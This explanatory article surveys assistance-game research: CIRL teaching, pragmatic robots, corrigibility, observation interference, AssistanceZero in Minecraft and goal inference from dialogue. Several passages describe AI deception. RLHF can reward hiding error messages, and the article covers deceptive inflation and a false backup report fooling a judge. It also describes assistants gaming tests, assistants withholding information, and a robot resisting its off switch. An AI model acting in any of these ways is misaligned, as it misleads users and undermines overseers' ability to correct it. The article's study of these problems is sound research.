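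In the office-supplies game, the robot does not need to change its policy when the human starts teaching. If it learns of the human's new habit and sees one paperclip and one staple, it concludes that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. If it sees two paperclips, its mean for θ is about 0.78 instead of 0.75, and it still makes 90 paperclips. Neither player can gain by changing policy, and this is also the optimal pair of policies.

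Teaching has a small benefit here. It changes the human's choice for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, and it raises the total reward, averaged over all values of θ, from 69 to about 69.3. Theorem 3 shows that teaching can increase the reward, but not by how much in general.

### Simulated lessons on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger apprenticeship game, in which a robot moves around a grid. The reward at each square depends on 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point on the grid and weaker with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. During the first half of the game, the human steers the robot by remote control. The robot then starts again from a random square and acts alone.

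The simulation compared expert demonstrations with instructive ones. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that place is. The instructive demonstrator visits both rewarding areas on the map, which gives the robot a much better idea of the whole reward function.

Working out the best possible lesson is itself a hard planning problem, so the simulated human used an approximation. The robot estimates θ from *feature counts*, which are the totals of each feature along the path it was steered along. The human first calculates φ_θ, the counts that the robot would expect on average from someone with the true θ. It then chooses the path τ that maximises

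φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the path's own feature counts. The first term is the reward collected on the path. The second is a penalty for counts that would give the robot the wrong impression, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to avoid this.

The researchers drew 500 reward parameters at random and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. Their main measure was *regret*, the difference between what the robot could have earned if it had known θ and what it earned using its estimate. Hadfield-Menell gives the figures in his thesis:

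| Number of features | Regret after expert demonstrations | Regret after instructive demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

Teaching removed almost all of the regret with 3 features and about three quarters of it with 10. With 10 features, however, the distance between the robot's estimate of the reward function and the true function fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Teaching can therefore help a robot act well even if the robot remains wrong about much of what the human wants.

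A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to steer fairly well but not perfectly. A robot that expects random steering learns nothing from the path. If it instead expects perfect steering, the human cannot show it which of the many values of θ with the same best path is true. When the robot expects some error, it expects different values of θ to produce at least slightly different paths, so the human has more ways to show it the true value.

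In all of these experiments, the human was a program with access to the robot's learning algorithm, so it could calculate what the robot would infer from a path. The results show how much a teacher with that knowledge could achieve, but they are not evidence that people would teach this way.

### Reading actions as lessons

In the grid experiment, only the human changed strategy. The robot was a *literal robot*, which treats every human action as an expert demonstration, even when the human is teaching. A robot that accounts for the teaching can learn more from the same action.

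A *pedagogic human* chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and a *pragmatic robot* interprets them on the assumption that they were chosen for that purpose. People do the same with language. If someone says they ate some of the biscuits, we conclude that they didn't eat all of them, because they would have said "all" if they had.

This creates a circular problem, because the human's best lesson depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on what it thinks the human is trying to teach. Reducing the game to a POMDP avoids the problem by planning both policies together, but it assumes that both players are rational and have coordinated in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) looks for a solution for cases where the human makes mistakes.

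They use *Boltzmann rationality*, a human model in which better actions are exponentially more likely. The probability that the human takes action aᴴ is

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) ),

where s is the state, b is the robot's belief and aᴿ is the robot's action, which the human sees before choosing. Q is the total reward that the two of them can expect from that point on. As in inverse reward design, β says how reliable the human is, with 0 meaning random choices.

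The human is pedagogic because Q takes the robot's belief into account. If an action will leave the robot better informed, and the robot will be more helpful as a result, then that action has a higher Q and the human is more likely to take it. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to update its belief:

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ).

Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the update depends on Q. Fisac and his co-authors therefore work backwards from the end of the game, finding values of Q and an updating rule at each step that are consistent with each other. They adapted the idea from research on how people teach each other. In that research, the teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing, whereas the human in CIRL wants to get the task done and teaches only when that helps.

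One test case is a cooking game called ChefWorld. In one example, the human wants tomato soup, but the robot initially thinks the human wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The salad also needs spinach, and the soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. On the second turn, the human waits.

When the human waits, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, since this would have been both useful and informative. It concludes that the human wants soup, and they finish it together. A literal robot sees the same actions but assumes that the human is behaving as if the robot already knew the recipe. Such a human might leave the spinach to the robot, so the robot learns much less from the wait and fails to work out that the human wants soup.

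Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the players would cook the right meal when there were four recipes and the robot started with no idea which one the human wanted:

| Human's reliability | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 2.5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot do about as well as a perfectly rational expert with a literal robot. At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that both pairs usually fail. Both the human and the robot differ between the columns, so the table does not show how the two robots would do with the same human. The humans were again mathematical models, and the pragmatic robot knew the formula that produced their behaviour.

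The game can also have more than one consistent solution, just as either kitchen cupboard could mean coffee. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the convention that stands out, and think robots will need to take this into account.

### Correcting a robot in one move

A pragmatic robot can also be easier to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a game in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds a third, and the robot sees where it went before adding the last.

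The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block loses 1. The robot initially assigns probability b to the low shape.

Suppose that the human wants the low shape and places a block at the side. The literal robot expects this from every expert who wants the low shape, and from half of those who want the tall one, because they don't mind which block goes first. By Bayes' rule, its new belief in the low shape is

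b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is below 1/3, the new belief is below 1/2, however rational the robot thinks the human is. For example, if b is 0.25, the new belief is 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top, and the human gets the wrong shape. The human can't avoid this by placing their own block on top, because the robot then becomes certain that they want the tall shape and finishes it.

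Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in a narrow, short-term sense. With the two placements the analysis allows, the human cannot change what the robot builds. They leave out other options, such as putting a block somewhere far away, because an expert would almost never do this. They suggest that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and stop.

The pragmatic robot first imagines an expert human, then a literal robot that learns from that expert and sometimes makes mistakes, and finally a pedagogic human who knows how the literal robot learns. It then interprets the real human's behavior as that of the pedagogic human.

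With b = 0.25 and a moderately noisy literal robot, the pedagogic human can expect the following rewards:

| What the human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

The two placements are no longer equally good for someone who wants the tall shape. A block on top makes the literal robot certain of the goal, while a block at the side leaves it unsure and more likely to make a mistake, so the human should start with the top. The pragmatic robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the human wants the low shape, and builds it. As the human approaches perfect rationality, the robot's belief in the low shape after seeing that block goes to 1 from any starting belief above 0. Starting the chain from an expert human also determines which placement means which shape.

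This depends on the human being very reliable. With β = 1 for the human in the same example, the pragmatic robot assigns the low shape a probability of only about 0.40 after the human places a block at the side, and it still builds the tall one. With β = 5, the probability is about 0.86. The argument also works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never did, then for b below 1/3 someone who wanted the tall shape would get it whichever block they placed, and a block at the side would be ambiguous again. As these imagined mistakes become rarer, the reliability required of the human grows exponentially.

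Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this short chain of reasoning gives an optimal policy pair in what they call *action-separable* games. In these games, the best teaching actions for each possible goal are not the best for any other goal. The players must also be able to earn as much reward while teaching as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game meets both conditions. The paperclip game doesn't, because the human has only three actions to signal infinitely many values of θ, and because a human with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to teach.

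The method first checks whether a game qualifies, and gives no solution if it doesn't. For games that qualify, it is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. The only test so far used the block game and had no human participants.

A robot that responds this strongly to a single action can also misread someone who isn't teaching. A person who wants the tall shape and doesn't care about the order will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the low shape. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a literal robot is the safer choice when it is unclear whether people are teaching.

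### Why a good assistant may withhold information

So far, both players have been able to see the whole state of the world. When each sees only part of it, the robot also has information to give the human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* shows that the robot should sometimes hide information from the human, even though they share the same reward.

An assistant's action is *observation interference* if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human strictly more information. An observation gives strictly more information than another if the human could produce the second from the first, for instance by deleting parts of it, but not the reverse.

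An optimal assistant often has no reason to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine with logging off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas RLHF can give a model an incentive to hide error messages to get better ratings.

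If the human can see everything the assistant sees, there is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never interferes. This guarantee no longer holds when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions work with the other software on the machine, but it can only remove versions from the list. If the list has six versions and only two are compatible, a human choosing at random succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant hides the other four, the human always succeeds, even if they don't realise that anything is missing.

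Hiding versions can help because the removals themselves convey information. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can infer from the shorter list which versions will work, which they couldn't do from the full list. Each removal is interference when considered as a single action, but the assistant's policy as a whole is informative. This is therefore consistent with the classic result in decision theory that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. There is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the level of its whole policy.

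The assistant also has no need to hide versions if it can tell the human which ones work. If it can send the human any number of messages without penalty, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. But in practice, reading messages takes time, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what they want. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only slightly about which company made the processor. The assistant doesn't know this, and will later have to choose a computer for them. If both computers have ordinary processors, the person's choice reveals only their slight preference about the company. The assistant can learn the stronger preference by making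 one of the computers look like a graphics machine.

This trick is useful only if the human picks the option they like best. The two could instead agree on a code in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics machines", but few people would choose a computer they like less in order to send a message. If the two can communicate freely in both directions, the assistant can ask and doesn't need the trick, though asking before every decision could be tedious if there are many.

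Human error is another reason to withhold information. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual identifies the better setting and gives its value, while a summary only identifies it. After reading the summary, a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 expects the better setting to be worth 4, chooses it about 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, they almost always choose correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but choose wrongly about 27% of the time when it is worth 1. Their average is then 3.86, so the assistant should show them the summary.

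The difference is small and comes from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If people err for other reasons, such as losing patience with a long document, the summary may be better or worse than calculated here.

A simulation in the same paper tests how many products an assistant should hide before a human chooses one of five. Each product has one quality that only the human can see and another that the assistant may be able to see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more products it should hide, up to the point where hiding more would discard too much of what the human knew. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one, in effect making the choice itself, even though it knew less about the products than the human did.

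*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* uses the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can account for the interference. They may end up less certain about the world, but their beliefs will still be accurate on average. People who use real assistants rarely know the policy. For example, an assistant that searches the web and returns a summary leaves out most of what it found, and the user can't easily tell whether it did so for their benefit. As one remedy, the paper proposes that assistants disclose when they have withheld something and let the user override the decision.

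## Can these games be solved, and do the resulting assistants help people?

The office-supplies game has one move for each player, and the block game has two possible goals. A useful assistant has to handle many more moves and goals. The number of rules that the coordinator has to consider grows exponentially with the number of values of θ. Researchers have since found a way to avoid this growth and trained an assistant for a game with an enormous number of goals. They have also shown how well any efficient algorithm can do.

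### One calculation for each goal

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the exponential number of rules by using the fact that the human knows θ.

A standard POMDP solver works backwards from the end of the game. It builds *conditional plans*, each of which gives the robot an action now and a follow-up plan for every action the human might take. For each plan, the solver stores the reward it would earn from every combination of world state and θ. To predict what a human with a given θ will do, the solver uses these stored values to find the human's best action, so it never has to list complete rules for the human's behavior.

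For example, suppose the kitchen robot's plan is to wait, then make coffee if the left cupboard opens and tea if the right one opens. With two cupboards and two drinks, there are four possible rules for the human, but the solver makes only two comparisons, one for each drink. A person who wants coffee gets 10 on the next step by opening the left cupboard and 0 by opening the right one, and the reverse is true for a person who wants tea. Each would therefore open the matching cupboard, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. With 3 human actions and 10 values of θ, the solver makes 10 such comparisons for each plan, while the coordinator had to consider 59,049 rules.

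A *Bellman update* is the equation that gives a plan's value at one step from the values of its follow-up plans at the next. In the modified version, the value of a plan σ is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ),

where aᴿ is the robot's first action under the plan, v(aᴴ) is the follow-up plan after the human's action aᴴ, and the sum runs over next states s′. The solver takes the maximum separately for each θ. Malik and his co-authors prove that the resulting policy is still optimal, and that the number of options at each step falls from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|.

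The same change allows for humans who make mistakes. The solver replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighting each by its probability. This works for any human model in which those probabilities depend on how much each action would earn. If the person in the kitchen is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, they open the matching cupboard about 73% of the time, and the robot's plan is worth about 6.6 instead of 9.

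Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a cooking game with two ingredients:

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Extra ingredients slowed both methods much more than extra recipes did, because each plan still needs a follow-up for every human action, so the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of those actions. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For larger games, including one with about 10¹⁰ states, the researchers applied the same idea to approximate solvers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this kind of planning still too slow to run while an assistant is working, so they looked for games that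 one round of reasoning can solve.

### Cooking with and without teaching

Malik and his co-authors could solve slightly larger games, which let them compare CIRL with IRL on a joint cooking task. The IRL pair was an expert human and a robot that interpreted the human's actions literally. With three ingredients, the CIRL pair made the right meal every time, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

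In one case, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. In the IRL version, a human who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread, so the robot often can't tell which meal they want. In the CIRL version, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. As in ChefWorld, the robot can rule out the other dish when the human waits.

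Teaching also made the pair less sensitive to human error. In a version with four recipes, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if the human was error-prone (Boltzmann-rational). When the human did not teach, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational human and 40% with an error-prone one.

The humans in these comparisons were simulated. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people, which they call "very preliminary". They saw some signs that people teach a robot they are working with, and that a CIRL robot can make better use of the teaching than an IRL robot.

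### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Seven years later, researchers had still solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues then built a much larger game in a simplified copy of the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each cell holds one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house, so the blueprint is θ.

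At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes the structure further away. The blueprints come from an earlier study in which people built whatever houses they liked. The researchers set some of these houses aside for testing.

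There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, too many for any program to store a probability for each. But houses have walls, floors and roofs, so an assistant can guess a good deal about the blueprint from a few blocks. It can dig the foundation knowing very little about the blueprint, though it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

The researchers first fixed a model of the human, so what they had to solve was an assistance POMDP.

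### Why ordinary training failed

The first attempt used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that plays many games and adjusts a neural network to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house from a known blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden, the trained assistant built almost nothing.

Laidlaw and his co-authors think the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn from. The reward depends partly on the human's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about where a block goes will sometimes be wrong and lose a point. A game can last 1,500 steps, so the effect of any one action is hard to pick out. Early in training, the easiest pattern to learn is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the network stops doing either.

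They tried more than 20 variants of PPO. These are the main ones, tested over 1,000 games with unseen houses and a simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory of earlier steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … also rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
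| … also trained to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise, but then the players no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

### Guessing the goal, then planning

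AssistanceZero, the last row of the table, separates predicting the blueprint from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses moves by *tree search*, which means it simulates many possible continuations of the game and favours the moves that turn out well. The simulation requires the state each move leads to and the reward that follows. Neither is available in an assistance game, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on θ.

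AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, or *heads*, all based on the history of the game so far:

- The policy head suggests which actions are worth trying.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives a probability for each type of block in each cell of the blueprint.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

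The first two also exist in AlphaZero. The other two supply the information that the search is missing.

Each simulation starts from the current situation. The search picks an assistant action, favouring those with high estimated value and those it has seldom tried. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities, works out the resulting state, and adds the average reward over the possible blueprints:

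R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h′),

where the sum runs over θ and h′ is the history including the two new actions. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, takes the value head's estimate for that situation, and updates the values of all the actions that led there. After many simulations, the assistant mostly chooses the action that the search tried most often.

For example, if the network gives a probability p that an empty cell should contain a brick, placing a brick there is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant gains only if p is above one half. The guess about the blueprint changes with each simulated human action, so the search can also find that waiting for the human's next action is better.

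The network learns from games with the simulated human. The training program has the true blueprint, so it can correct the network's guesses directly instead of relying on a noisy score to reveal the mistakes. The network tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its earlier guesses. In a smaller test, removing this penalty cut the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%. Removing the network's memory cut it to zero, which makes sense because the evidence about the blueprint is spread over the whole game.

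When the researchers switched off the search after training and let the policy head act alone, the assistant still built 27% of the house. Its advantage over PPO therefore did not come from doing more computation during the game.

### Modelling people from 18 recordings

An assistant trained with a simulated human is useful only if real people behave like the simulated one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in Minecraft over 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

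They compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated the recordings, using different parts of the data. The other three used piKL, a method that runs a tree search starting from an imitator's predictions and picks actions that earn more reward than the imitator's but still look human. The table shows how four of the models did when building alone. Prediction error is measured as cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives low probability to what people actually did.

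| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning models, trained only to earn reward, built much faster than people and predicted human behavior poorly. The imitation model predicted it well, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people. piKL predicted nearly as well and built at roughly the same pace as people. The assistants trained with the two reinforcement-learning models also did worst when paired with other human models, an example of how errors in the human model carry over to the assistant.

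Models trained to imitate people predicted their actions better when given earlier steps than when given only the current state, perhaps because a player's history shows how skilled they are.

### Sixteen people and three assistants

For the final tests, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the piKL model and compared it with an imitator built like a conventional AI assistant. They pretrained the imitator on 10,000 simulated building sessions, with the blueprint removed, to predict what a builder would do next. They then fine-tuned it to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. The simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero.

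They then recruited 16 people. Each built one house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied between participants, to allow for their getting faster with practice, and nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
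|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned imitator | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

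These results are good evidence that an assistant trained in this way can help real people with a goal it is not given. The difference between the two AI assistants is large, even for a study of 16 people. But the imitator was trained on only nine recorded sessions of expert help, so its low rating may partly reflect a lack of data. The participants also had a blueprint on the screen, so they knew exactly what to build and a program could check every block, whereas people who ask for help in ordinary life often have only a rough idea of what they want.

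Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a full RLHF assistant. Standard RLHF would require people to compare single actions, but more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that for language models, fine-tuning on examples alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF. Still, the experiment shows an advantage over imitation, but the claim that assistance games are better than RLHF rests on argument.

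### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to play close to optimally. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published algorithms with such a guarantee for their simpler, repeated version of the game. In each round, the human learns their current preference θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The preference can change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Unlike the robot in CIRL, this assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn by trial and error how to respond to each action.

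The guarantees concern an approximate version of assistance regret, which compares the players' reward with only a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

regret = α · (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward received).

For example, suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 700. With α = 1, their regret is 200. The main theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This lowers the target to about 569, which the players beat.

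These games are hard to solve because they have so many pairs of policies. With 10 preferences and 3 actions for each player, there are 3¹⁰ × 3³, or about 1.6 million. Ananthakrishnan and her co-authors avoid searching every pair by treating the assistant's policy as a menu, in which each human action "orders" a particular response. Once the menu is fixed, the human orders whatever best suits their current preference, so only the menu has to be optimised. Adding an item to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one, because the human is more likely to have a good option already. Functions with these diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and efficient methods can get at least 1 − 1/e of their maximum.

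The two players also have to coordinate without a shared planner. The human's algorithm works out a good menu from past preferences and changes it rarely. The assistant learns separately how to respond to each human action and adapts quickly when the menu changes. With these algorithms, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code for the human to announce a new menu, regret grows only as √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

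No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely believed to be hard. Suppose the human can send only k different signals, and each of the assistant's responses satisfies some set of preferences. The best menu contains the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences. Finding it is the *maximum coverage* problem, which computer scientists already knew was hard to approximate any better than this. Many particular games are easy, but this worst-case result means that no improvement to the 2018 method could make every assistance game easy to solve.

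The guarantee also fails if the preferences can depend on the players' earlier actions. With two human actions and at least three possible preferences, an opponent who chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can force an average regret of at least 1/6 per round, however long the game lasts. People's preferences rarely change in such an adversarial way, and a bigger practical limitation is that the human must also follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which ordinary users won't do.

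### Goals that come up in conversation

In Minecraft, the designers could describe every possible goal as a grid of blocks, but people who talk to a language model can ask for almost anything and often refine their requests as they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines *open-universe assistance games*, which replace the single fixed θ with a set of goals in ordinary language. This set can grow, shrink or change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. For example, a shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks about allergies.

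Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so Ma and her co-authors use language models to approximate each part of the calculation, in a method called GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"). After each exchange, one model proposes sets of goals the user might have, including some the user has only hinted at. The method then drops the sets that no longer seem likely and ranks the rest. Finally, a model chooses whether to act or ask another question, based on the ranking and the conversation.

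In one version of GOOD, a model compares two sets of goals at a time and judges which is more likely given the conversation. Each comparison adds two winning points to the winner and two losing points to the loser, with smaller adjustments for ties. A set's score is α/(α + β), where α is its winning points plus one and β is its losing points plus one. The assistant treats a set as likely enough to act on if its score is at least 0.85 and the estimate is not too uncertain. A set with no losses passes after three wins, when its score is 7/8 = 0.875, but not after two, when its score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

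Ma and colleagues' method still acts on a belief about what the user wants, but it is far from solving the game. Its scores come from a language model's judgements rather than from Bayes' rule with an explicit human model, and a language model picks the action without calculating which one has the highest expected reward. They do not claim that the method is optimal.

A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates always included the correct answer, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly found it 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, no better than the simpler methods. Ranking therefore helps only if the right goal is among the candidates.

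The full tests covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. GPT-4o-mini played the users, following written profiles such as that of a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. Other language models scored the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round.

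This is weaker evidence than the Minecraft study, partly because no real users took part in the conversations. Ma and colleagues also tried several configurations of GOOD, so the best of them had an advantage over the baselines. GOOD scored much higher for interpretability, but the scoring rules penalised any assistant that did not display its goals. In a small check, human raters mostly ranked the methods in the same order as the language-model judges, with correlations of 0.99 for part of the shopping test and 0.85 for part of the robot test.

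### Who decides whether the assistant succeeded?

The main safety argument for replacing RLHF with assistance games is that an assistant would no longer gain by misleading people. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formalizes the problem with RLHF when human raters see only part of what an AI system did. Suppose that training for high ratings produces a policy that is not truly the best one, and that the best policy would not get the highest ratings. Then the trained policy must engage in more *deceptive inflation* (getting raters to overestimate its results) than the best policy would, more *overjustification* (giving up real reward to make good results more visible), or both.

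In an assistance game the true θ determines the reward, but training requires a way to calculate it. In the Minecraft experiment, a program compares the house with the blueprint block by block, and no assistant can get a false score from it. The human can also see the whole house, so the assistant has little opportunity to deceive anyone. The experiment therefore could not test whether assistance games reduce deception.

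Laidlaw and colleagues outline a possible training method for language models but have not tried it. Each message counts as an action, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model plays a user who wants the task done. Another reads the description and judges at the end of the conversation whether the assistant has done it, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score. The method would also encourage the assistant to ask questions, because a good answer late in the conversation depends on what it has learned earlier. RLHF encourages this much less because it usually rates one reply at a time.

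This argument depends on the judge being harder to fool than the user. The judge has the advantage of knowing the task description, and the researchers assume it is as capable as the assistant. But if it only reads the conversation, it sees only part of what happened, like the human raters in RLHF. Suppose an assistant says it has backed up a user's files when the backup failed. A judge who cannot inspect the disk may believe it, and training will then reward the false report. For language models, Laidlaw and his co-authors claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception".

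They also suggest checking programming assistants more strictly by scoring the finished code with tests the user never sees. The assistant then has a reason to fix bugs the user would not notice. This works as far as the tests cover what the user cares about, but an assistant could still gain by writing code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere.

### Language models and simulated users

By 2026, researchers were training language models in ways that resemble this outline. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts from a large collection of real conversations and uses a language model to summarise each user's goal. A simulated user then talks to the assistant for up to five turns, and reinforcement learning improves the assistant. A judge has information about the user's goal that the assistant lacks, so it can check whether the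 assistant dealt with that goal. This setup has the main ingredients of an assistance game: a hidden goal, a model of the human, and a reward that depends on the goal.

The quality of the simulated user matters here as much as it did in Minecraft. A language model prompted to act as a user tends to be too cooperative, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that this can make assistants look better than they are. It introduces a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation, which behaves more like real users. In an experiment in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators performed better than those trained with prompted ones.

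As of October 2026, no developer of a widely used assistant appears to have announced training it by solving an assistance game. Developers publish few details of their training, so some may already use parts of the method, such as simulated users or hidden tests, without linking them to assistance games.

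## Does uncertainty make a machine accept being switched off?

A robot whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while switched off. Russell claims that a machine uncertain about its objective has a reason to let people switch it off, because a person who reaches for the switch reveals something about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this claim into a CIRL game with a single decision.

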